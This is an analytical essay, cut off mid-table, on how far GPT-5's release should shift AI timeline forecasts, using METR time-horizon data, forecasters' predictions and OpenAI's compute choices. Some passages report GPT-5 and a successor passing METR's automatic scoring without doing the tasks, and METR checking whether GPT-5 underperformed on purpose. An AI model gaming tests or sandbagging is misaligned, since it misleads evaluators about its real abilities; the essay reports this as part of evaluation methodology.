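It was fair to hold GPT-5 to a high standard. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* recalled that people had used "GPT-5" as shorthand for the next generation of AI since GPT-4 appeared. OpenAI chose to use that name, and its launch announcement promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", which included o3. A critic can fairly reply that OpenAI invited comparison with the leap to GPT-4 and then failed to match it.

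This is a fair complaint about marketing but weaker evidence about the pace of AI, because GPT-5 does well in the comparison with GPT-4 that its name invited. It didn't give critics the sudden jump that ChatGPT's users experienced in March 2023, when they moved to GPT-4 from a much weaker model. Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI had little competition then and already had GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT. By 2025 OpenAI had rivals and released its improvements as they came. If it had not released o1 and o3, the same GPT-5 would probably have astonished people.

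Anyone who predicted that GPT-5 would be as far beyond o3 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-3 was wrong, and should give less weight to whatever led to that prediction. But expecting progress to continue at its usual yearly rate did not imply a jump that large, whatever OpenAI called the model.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

With many comparisons available, an enthusiast can cite the AIME papers and a sceptic can cite the December preview of o3. Choosing a baseline after seeing the result also weakens the evidence. Suppose there are three possible baselines, and against each one GPT-5 has a 30% chance of looking like a small step if transformative AI is near and a 60% chance if it is far. A forecaster who commits to one baseline beforehand and then sees a small step has a likelihood ratio of one half, which lowers the estimated chance that transformative AI is near from, for example, 25% to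 14%.

Now suppose she sees all three results before choosing a baseline, and picks the one that makes GPT-5 look worst. If the results are independent, at least one will look small in 66% of near worlds and 94% of far ones. The ratio is about 0.7, so her forecast should fall only to 19%. If she forgets that she had three chances and still applies the ratio of one half, she will lengthen her timeline too much.

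The remedy is to compare progress per unit of time, and to choose the measure, the older model and the expected rate before the new model comes out.

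## Checking GPT-5 against forecasts made before its release

Shortly before the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a forecast that GPT-5's time horizon, as measured by METR, would be about 2 hours 45 minutes. He started from o3's time horizon and assumed a doubling every four months. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Whether that counts as a miss depends on how precisely anyone can measure a time horizon.

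### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR first works out how long its tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to try most of the longer tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

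An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the *h* and β that make the model's actual results most probable. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.83. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

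To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws thousands of random samples from its data, with some tasks repeated and others left out, and refits the curve to each. The middle 95% of the results form the error bar. For GPT-5 it ran from 1 hour to 4.5 hours, according to *tdko's shortform*, a series of forum posts about METR's results. The true figure could easily be half or twice the published one.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If METR chose unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 212 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Horizons seemed to grow faster among models released in 2024 and early 2025, though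 the difference was hard to distinguish from noise.

### The forecasts and the result

Greenblatt used the faster trend. He expected GPT-5 about four months after OpenAI released o3, which had a horizon of about an hour and a half, so one doubling gave three hours. He lowered this to 2.75 hours because of early reports about GPT-5, the disappointing result of Claude Opus 4, the steepness of the trend and his suspicion that METR's tasks might understate the horizons of more capable models. He first forecast 3.5 hours because he mistakenly thought o3's horizon was two hours.

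Greenblatt also described what would change his mind. A horizon of more than six hours, two doublings beyond o3, would be far above trend and would suggest that very fast progress in software engineering was likely to continue. (He first wrote eight hours, then corrected it.) GPT-5 could only have reached six hours if the horizon had doubled every 58 days since o3, which he thought plausible but unlikely. A result below trend would be a strong argument against expecting a speed-up from more reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

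Peter Wildeford's statistical model predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. He gave these numbers in an article written after the launch, so they are weaker evidence of foresight than Greenblatt's forecast, which was public beforehand.

METR's result was 17% below Greenblatt's median and 21% below Wildeford's. If horizons double every four months, the first gap is about a month of progress and the second about six weeks. Wildeford's interval is symmetrical around his central estimate, and if his distribution was roughly bell-shaped, he gave about a one in four chance of a result this low or lower. Both forecasters were a little too optimistic, but they were extending the same series of METR results, so the second miss adds little evidence beyond the first.

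METR tested GPT-5 Thinking directly, so ChatGPT's router did not affect the result. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped the evaluators conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was about 25 minutes, compared with 20 for o3. Kwa and colleagues had found that 80% horizons double about as fast as 50% ones. At that rate, GPT-5's would have been about 29 minutes. GPT-5 looks worse on this measure than on METR's 50% one, and Greenblatt had suggested beforehand that the 80% figure might be the better guide if METR's longest tasks proved unreliable. But the error bar runs from 8 to 65 minutes, so the four-minute shortfall means very little.

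The 80% figure is more useful for checking much bolder predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a graph showing a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. tdko read the curve as reaching an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. To get there from GPT-5's 25 minutes, the horizon would have had to double about every 45 days for the rest of the year. tdko considered this strong evidence against the curve. tdko added that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best models scored about 75%.

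One of the scenario's forecasters replied that the curve was a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the central path of the original. He agreed that progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*. GPT-5's score of 74.9% on the same coding test, SWE-bench Verified, was also below more moderate predictions. A reader of Greenblatt's forecast had calculated that a time horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes would correspond to a score of 78% to 80%, and personally expected one in the low 80s.

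### The trend from o3 to GPT-5

METR published its reports on o3 and GPT-5 on the days OpenAI released the models, 113 days apart, according to METR's *Evaluation reports*. METR's later tables give o3 a horizon of 94 minutes, which leads to two predictions for GPT-5:

- with a doubling time of seven months (212 days), 94 × 2^(113/212) ≈ 136 minutes
- with a doubling time of four months (122 days), 94 × 2^(113/122) ≈ 179 minutes

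GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes was almost exactly on the long-run trend of doubling every seven months, and below the faster trend that Greenblatt had used. The same tables round the horizon to 138 minutes, which is 1.47 times o3's and implies a doubling time of 204 days.

The agreement with the seven-month trend is partly luck, because two models released less than four months apart are a poor basis for estimating a rate. Other starting points give quite different answers:

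| Earlier model | Its 50% horizon | Days before GPT-5 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 164 | 126 days |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 113 | 204 days |
| Grok 4 | 109 minutes | 29 | 85 days |

Grok 4 held the previous record, but OpenAI released GPT-5 only a month after it, so small errors in either model's horizon greatly change the implied rate of progress. The rate also depends on whether the comparison starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, asked whether progress would slow to that rate for at least four months before 2026. One trader argued that it had not yet slowed that much, since GPT-5 had doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon in less than six months. Starting from o3 would have given a doubling time of nearly seven months.

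Both calculations are correct. The horizon rose very quickly, from 56 to 94 minutes, in the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, then more slowly until GPT-5. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time had been about 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. He noted that the faster pace in 2025 could reflect a single jump when o3 appeared, followed by progress at close to the historical rate. On that reading, GPT-5 would disappoint someone who had projected o3's jump forward, but not someone using the six-year trend.

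### Why a leap is easier to recognise than a shortfall

Greenblatt warned before the launch that it would be harder to tell whether GPT-5 was below trend than whether it was far above it. GPT-5 was almost certain to be somewhat better than o3, so even a poor result would probably be close to two hours, which METR can't reliably distinguish from three. A result above six hours would be hard to mistake for either.

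We can estimate this roughly by taking METR's error bars at face value. Suppose that the measured horizon is within a factor of two of the true one 95% of the time, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column of the table shows how likely METR would then be to measure 137 minutes, compared with how likely that would be if the seven-month trend were exactly right.

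| True horizon of GPT-5 | Doubling time since o3 | Relative chance of measuring 137 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 115 minutes | about 390 days | 0.88 |
| 136 minutes | 212 days | 1 |
| 179 minutes | 122 days | 0.75 |
| 360 minutes | 58 days | 0.02 |

The measurement is strong evidence against a leap to six hours, but it barely distinguishes the other three cases. METR would have been nearly as likely to get the same result if progress since o3 had slowed to little more than half its historical rate. The comparison with o3 is somewhat more informative than this suggests, because METR's errors for the two models partly cancel out. Even so, "on trend" is a weak finding. It didn't justify saying in August 2025 that METR had disproved a slowdown, or treating the miss of half an hour as a sign of one.

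A lead author on the time-horizon paper later made a similar point on METR's website, writing that it made little sense to care whether a new model was just short of the best existing one, or 10% or 20% ahead of it. He also thought that reasonable differences in the rules for timing humans could alone change the horizons by more than a quarter, which is more than either forecaster missed by.

### The re-measurement of January 2026

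In January 2026 METR tested 14 of its models again on an enlarged set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* explains that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. It also switched to different software for running the tests. METR calls the new set TH1.1 and the original TH1. GPT-5 gained more from the change than o3 did:

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, with 95% interval | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
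| GPT-5, with 95% interval | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Doubling time implied by the pair | 204 days | 137 days |
| Seven-month prediction for GPT-5 | 136 minutes | 175 minutes |
| Four-month prediction for GPT-5 | 179 minutes | 230 minutes |

OpenAI hadn't changed either model, but GPT-5 was now much closer to the four-month trend than to the seven-month one. Greenblatt's forecast also looks more accurate. He had expected GPT-5's horizon to be about 1.83 times o3's, and the measured ratio was 1.47 on the old tasks and 1.77 on the new ones.

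The new tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because METR's two estimates for early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while those for the newest models rose. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. It considered the new set better overall, but had no strict rule for choosing the tasks. The change of software mattered less, though not for every model. On the old tasks, the new software cut o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78.

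A crude calculation shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the tasks. If METR's errors for o3 and GPT-5 were perfectly correlated, so that both models were at the bottom of their intervals or both at the top, the doubling time between them would be 147 to 225 days on TH1 and 90 to 171 days on TH1.1. The TH1 range excludes a four-month doubling time, and the TH1.1 range excludes a seven-month one. Both ranges are for the same two models, so the true uncertainty must be wider than either, even with this generous assumption.

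METR then found that its curve-fitting software had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even a small correction can noticeably change a doubling time calculated from only two models. For example, taking 10% off GPT-5's horizon and nothing off o3's would lengthen the doubling time from 137 days to about 168.

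Forecasters in August 2025 had only the first set of results, from which they could reasonably conclude that GPT-5 was below the fast trend. That conclusion is less certain now, because the larger set of tasks suggests that progress between o3 and GPT-5 was faster than it seemed at the time. Neither set shows progress falling behind the long-run rate.

### What the measure misses

METR's original set had few tasks long enough to challenge a model like GPT-5. Only 14 took people eight hours or more, and METR had human times for just six of those. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of that length, five of them with human times. METR estimated the other lengths, and thinks about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Its analysis suggests that these errors had little effect on the 50% horizons of models as early as GPT-5, but made the 80% horizons look too short.

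Another reason not to read much into GPT-5's small shortfall at 80% is that METR reads both horizons off the same curve. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and may raise the 50% one. In METR's original results, Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3 but a shorter 80% horizon, of 15 minutes.

Some of the tasks were also broken. When METR examined failed attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, it found tasks with ambiguous instructions and others that needed tools the agent didn't have. METR reported that leaving out seven of these tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, to roughly 2 hours 55 minutes, which is almost exactly what Wildeford had predicted.

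This does not make the forecasts a success, though. METR looked for faults only among the failures, so it would have missed errors that let a model pass too easily. The broken tasks may also have lowered the results of o3 and the earlier models from which the forecasters extrapolated. And the forecasters were predicting METR's published figure, which was 2 hours 17 minutes.

Cheating raises a similar problem. Models sometimes satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the task, and METR's reviewers rescore clear cases as failures. METR caught GPT-5 cheating many times. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where METR gives the size of the effect, counting 14 such attempts as failures reduced the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Rescoring seems fair, since a programmer who rigged the tests wouldn't get credit for the work either. But rescoring 4% of the longer attempts changed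 the result by about an hour, twice the error in Greenblatt's forecast.

The most important limitation is that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as changing circumstances or a need to coordinate with others. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length.

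METR's own research had shown that AI's test results could differ greatly from its performance in practice. In a randomised trial with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. When METR gave an AI agent some of the same tasks, its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review.

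So a user who found GPT-5 no better than o3 at legal drafting or research mathematics could be right even though METR's result was on trend. But messiness mostly affects how well models do at a given moment. It would hide a slowdown only if models were improving more slowly on messy tasks than on clean ones, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of that in the models they tested, all of which came before GPT-5. Between early 2023 and early 2025, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points on both the messier and the cleaner half of tasks shorter than an hour.

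## Allowing for what OpenAI was trying to build

Greenblatt and Wildeford treated GPT-5 as evidence of how far AI had come by August 2025. But GPT-5 was also a product, and a company deciding what to sell has to consider how much a model costs to train and run, and how soon it can be ready. If OpenAI could have offered a much better model but had business reasons not to, a modest GPT-5 is weaker evidence about the technology.

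A reader raised this objection with Greenblatt on Redwood Research's blog, suggesting that OpenAI had wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model that could do so, put pressure on Anthropic with low prices, and avoid alarming the public about AI. The last motive seems unlikely, given that OpenAI's chief executive advertised the launch with a picture of the Death Star, but the other two are more plausible.

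### Less training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI had used about 100 times more of it for each new whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used even less than GPT-4.5.

Continuing the pattern would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run these models. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. The run would probably have used around half of them for three months. He called this "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed the chips to answer users' questions and run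 experiments. OpenAI would also have had to link several data centres, which is less efficient than training in one place.

OpenAI therefore could not have trained a GPT-5 that followed the old pattern that summer, however well it might have worked. But it had already trained GPT-4.5, so it could have done another run of that size, and it is harder to explain why it used less compute for GPT-5.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a cheaper way to improve models than pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models made it possible to get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of better post-training, which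 cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. It also thinks that tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. In the original example, tripling post-training would add $4 million, compared with $400 million for pre-training.

These figures are only a rough guide to OpenAI's actual costs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than Grok 4, whose cost it estimates at around $500 million. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $170 million to $790 million. The ten-fold saving is just as rough, because Epoch AI had limited data and the saving depends on the benchmark.

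GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The size of the final run also depends partly on what is counted. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of that model's compute could reasonably be included.

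Better evidence about the pre-training came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of how well its models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports each model's log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment in a text before seeing it. A lower score means better prediction. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. The scores are for *base models*, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained.

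Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5 released almost three years after GPT-4. The exception was GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The scores don't include the compute used for each model, but they fit Epoch AI's account well. In February 2025 OpenAI had a base model, GPT-4.5, that its main line would not match until 2026, and it built GPT-5 on a weaker one.

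### The cost of serving 700 million people

Wildeford counted 12 to 14 million paying users among ChatGPT's 700 million, so about 98% paid nothing. He thought OpenAI had built GPT-5 for the free users, because most already found the models clever enough and would benefit more from speed, reliability and a simpler menu. Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis went further in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, writing that heavy users should be disappointed because "this release wasn't for them". They thought OpenAI's largest opportunity was to earn money indirectly from free users, for instance through advertising.

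With so many users, small differences in running costs add up. Epoch AI estimated that from August to December 2025 OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference, the computing needed to run its models for paying and free users. That is consistent with Altman's remark, which Willison (2025) recorded, that OpenAI was "profitable on inference" and would be very profitable if it didn't have to pay for training. But OpenAI had little room for a more expensive model. If its models had cost twice as much to run for the same use, inference would have cost about $8 billion, about $2 billion more than revenue.

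The prices OpenAI charged developers also suggest that it cared about cost. These are the list prices in 2025 for a million tokens (words or fragments of words), with Gemini's price for prompts of ordinary length:

| Model | Text sent to the model | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 | $10 |
| Grok 4 | $3 | $15 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 | $75 |
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |

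GPT-5 matched Google's price and was far cheaper than Anthropic's best model. OpenAI had charged 60 times as much for text sent to GPT-4.5 and 15 times as much for its answers. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, because a company may accept a thin margin to win customers, and a reasoning model writes a lot of text before it answers. Still, it seems very unlikely that OpenAI would have made anything as expensive as GPT-4.5 the default for hundreds of millions of people. The low price also seems to have attracted business. Altman told reporters that API revenue roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*.

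The router's effect on costs is less clear. Doug and colleagues argued that it could send a simple question to a mini model that answers without reasoning or tools, for close to the cost of a web search. Where's Your Ed At's *How Does GPT-5 Work?* quoted and disputed this argument. Altman's figures suggest that the router also made expensive reasoning more common. According to The Decoder, he said soon after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

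OpenAI later removed the router for free users, who then had to select reasoning by hand again. The company said these users preferred the ordinary chat experience, while The Decoder pointed out that the router had also been costing OpenAI money. So the router let OpenAI decide who got expensive reasoning, but it probably didn't save money overall.

Epoch AI doubted that running costs had much to do with the choice of a small model. OpenAI could have trained a large model and then *distilled* it, which means training a smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers. The smaller model would have been cheap to run and might have kept much of the larger one's ability. This is a good reason to think running costs weren't the whole explanation. But OpenAI would have needed to finish the large model first, and it was short of time.

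### Competition and deadlines

OpenAI was struggling to stay ahead of its rivals in what Goldman (2025) called a ruthless race on launch day. Investors valued the company at $300 billion, and it was reportedly discussing a sale of employees' shares that would value it at $500 billion. Anthropic's models had consistently been better at programming. You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the informal name for a smaller Anthropic model from October 2024), and that OpenAI regarded this as "a big disaster".

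People had also been expecting a GPT-5 since at least November 2023. Understanding AI suggested that by early 2025 OpenAI needed to call some model GPT-5 but had none that could meet expectations. Wildeford likewise assumed that OpenAI had stopped trying to make a great leap because the pressure to release a GPT-5 had become too strong.

A deadline matters because a larger model takes longer to post-train. During reinforcement learning, it needs more time and compute for each attempt at a problem. Engineers also have to retest the methods at the new size, and someone has to design enough good problems. Epoch AI thinks applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time or experiments than OpenAI could spare. Transformer suggested that OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger model, but that its rivals made waiting unattractive.

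Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that this is how it made the decision. The rivals and their results are documented, but the claim that OpenAI would have built something larger with another six months is an inference. Transformer's article adds little independent support, since it relies heavily on You and its author had copy-edited Epoch AI's piece.

### Stronger models held back

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI had at least one model that was better than GPT-5 at difficult mathematics. On 19 July Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, under the same time limits as the contestants and without tools or internet access. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three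 former medallists marked them for OpenAI. Wei said that GPT-5 was coming soon but that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

According to Roytburg, Altman made a broader claim at his dinner with reporters the following month. "We have better models, and we just can't offer them," he said, because OpenAI lacked the capacity. He didn't say which models he meant or how much better they were, and he had a reason to reassure people after a bad week. The Olympiad result is much stronger evidence, since OpenAI published the proofs and anyone with the training could check them. But it is also narrower, because a model can excel at competition mathematics without being much better than GPT-5 at running a business or writing a legal brief.

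The Olympiad model matters most as a response to Litt's tests. They were some of the best evidence that GPT-5 was a small step, but OpenAI had already made more progress in mathematics than he could see. GPT-5 was therefore the wrong model for judging whether AI had stalled in mathematics in the summer of 2025.

AI companies almost always have something better in development than what they are selling, so the Olympiad model doesn't by itself show that progress was faster than it looked from GPT-5. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released a version of it about four months later. If the delay is always four months, released models improve at the same rate as unreleased ones, just four months later. Unreleased models would show that the public record understates the pace of progress only if the delay were growing.

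Google DeepMind's experience suggests why the gap exists. Its system also won gold at the Olympiad with 35 points, and the competition's official markers confirmed the result. On 1 August Google began selling a version of this system to subscribers on its $250-a-month plan. That version was faster and more practical for everyday use, but it reached only bronze-medal level in Google's tests.

### Would OpenAI have kept a much better model to itself?

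OpenAI had strong reasons to release a much better model in August 2025 if it had one ready. GPT-5 was roughly level with its rivals on most tests, bettors in prediction markets had lost confidence in the company within an hour, and investors were deciding what its shares were worth. A model clearly ahead of Google's and Anthropic's would have helped with all three.

Limited capacity is a good reason not to give an expensive model to 700 million people, but a much weaker reason not to sell it to anyone. OpenAI already had a $200-a-month Pro subscription and an API for which it could set any price. It had offered GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers and developers first, despite the model's enormous cost. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, Pro subscribers also got GPT-5 Pro, which Litt had found little better than o3 at mathematics. Platformer reported that OpenAI raised paying users' limits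 on its reasoning models within a week of the launch, so it had at least some capacity to spare.

OpenAI could still have had a much better model that was unfinished, or too expensive to offer to even a few thousand customers. The Olympiad system may have been both. But a company can finish a model or wait for new data centres, and competition gives it a strong reason to hurry. A forecaster could reasonably have allowed for some months of hidden progress. Allowing for years would have meant assuming that OpenAI was keeping a much better model secret with no incentive to do so.

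### What the choice of a small model reveals

The excuse can also be used against the people who make it. If OpenAI deliberately built GPT-5 on a small base, it may have done so because it had learned that a larger one wasn't worth having.

Wildeford raised this possibility because GPT-5 answered quickly. A larger model usually takes longer to produce each word, so he guessed that GPT-5 used something like the base of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4.5's. He had hoped to see what GPT-4.5 could do once OpenAI had trained it to reason. He thought that either OpenAI gave up some ability for speed or using GPT-4.5 as the base didn't help. The second explanation would strongly suggest that bigger pre-training runs no longer gave sufficient returns. This would matter for timelines because many forecasts with early dates assume that companies can use much larger data centres to make much better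 models.

The usual reply is that pre-training still worked, but post-training gave more improvement per dollar in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that can get the same improvement for $4 million or $400 million will spend the $4 million, even if the improvement would be worth $400 million to it. It would make the same choice if pre-training had stopped helping altogether. OpenAI's choice therefore shows that pre-training was worse value than post-training at the time, but it is a poor guide to whether pre-training was still worth paying for.

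Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made this argument in a post that Transformer quoted. He wrote that pre-training "isn't dead" and was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. McGrew knew the company's methods well, but he is hardly neutral about the future of a research programme he used to run.

Other models offer some evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. GPT-4.5 solved four times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o without any training to reason, so the larger run did improve the model. Grok 4 is less encouraging. According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The returns from scale may have been falling, but Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suspected instead that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result with money, without its rivals' improvements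 in method.

OpenAI's record of log-perplexity now counts against the idea that pre-training had reached a permanent limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. This means the typical probability that the best model gives to the correct next fragment of text was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the record as support for his view that pre-training had kept working while reinforcement learning got the attention.

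The record is not conclusive about returns, though. Raschka wanted to see the same scores plotted against training compute, because otherwise nobody can tell how much OpenAI spent on the improvement. A company that gets little for each dollar can still make rapid progress by spending much more. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that the test text was small, and that the scores may not account for GPT-4o dividing text into fragments differently from GPT-4. That second problem could distort the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5's generation, but it would not explain an acceleration in 2026.

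### What each explanation predicted about the next flagship

In August 2025 a forecaster couldn't see OpenAI's training budget or its base models' scores, but she could ask what each explanation implied about the company's next major model.

| Explanation | Documented by the end of 2025 | Inferred | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training was the better buy | Reasoning models' large gains on tests | GPT-5's smaller training run, and the reason for it | A larger pre-training run once post-training becomes expensive |
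| Running costs | The number of users and the prices | That OpenAI kept the model small to save money | Cheap default models, with the largest gains in expensive versions |
| Deadlines | Rivals' models and their scores | That OpenAI would have built something larger with more time | More frequent, small releases for as long as the race stays close |
| Better models held back | The Olympiad result and Altman's remark | That any of them was much better across the board | A clearly stronger release within months |
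| Weak returns from pre-training | GPT-4.5's poor reception | That a larger base would not have helped GPT-5 | No return to larger runs, and slower progress as post-training becomes expensive |

The first and last rows are the most useful to compare because they make opposite predictions about pre-training. Epoch AI sided with the first. In September 2025 it forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute used in post-training for reasoning ten-fold every four months. If post-training started with a hundredth of the compute used in pre-training, it would catch up in eight months. After that, tripling it would double the total training compute. Epoch AI therefore thought that growth this fast couldn't last much longer than a year. Meanwhile, OpenAI was opening large new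 data centres, including the first parts of its Stargate project in Abilene, Texas.

Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good text for pre-training, or of suitable problems for reinforcement learning, could still hold developers back. You also didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 operations until 2027. So a modest model in early 2026 would not have refuted the forecast, though one trained with far more compute and no better than its predecessors would have seriously weakened it. When GPT-6 Astra arrived, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited large-scale work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

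## Calculating how much the launch should change a forecast

This example applies Bayes' rule to illustrative numbers, because nobody has reliable ones for how fast AI was improving in August 2025. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the answer depends heavily on some assumptions and hardly at all on others.

### Three hypotheses and one measurement

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability of full automation of AI R&D by the start of 2029. Before the launch, she considers three hypotheses about the pace of progress:

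- Very fast: more reinforcement learning works so well that the best models reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. In Redwood Research's article on GPT-5, Greenblatt gave this as an example of the very fast progress he had once thought plausible.
- Steady: horizons keep doubling every four to seven months, which puts GPT-5 between 136 and 179 minutes.
- Stalled: models have not improved since o3, so GPT-5's horizon is 94 minutes, the same as o3's.

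She gives these hypotheses probabilities of 15%, 60% and 25%. She thinks full automation by 2029 is 70% likely if progress is very fast, 20% if it is steady and 5% if it has stalled. Even with very fast progress, the chance is well below 100% because AI is much weaker at some kinds of work than at METR's tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on those tasks.

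Her forecast is the average of the three chances, weighted by how probable she finds each hypothesis:

0.15 × 70% + 0.60 × 20% + 0.25 × 5% ≈ 24%

METR then measures GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes. She needs to know how probable that result was under each hypothesis. She assumes that measured horizons scatter around the predicted one in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (a log-normal distribution) with a spread, or standard deviation, of 0.5. Leaving out a constant that is the same for all three hypotheses and cancels, the likelihood is

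exp(−½ × [ln(measured ÷ predicted) ÷ 0.5]²)

This equals 1 when the prediction is exactly right and falls towards 0 as the two horizons move apart. For the very fast hypothesis, eight hours is about 3.5 times 138 minutes. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is about 1.25, or two and a half spreads, which gives a likelihood of about 0.05. For the steady hypothesis, she averages over 136 to 179 minutes and gets about 0.95. The stalled hypothesis gets about 0.75.

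She multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 100%:

| Hypothesis | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 15% | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 1% |
| Steady | 60% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 74.5% |
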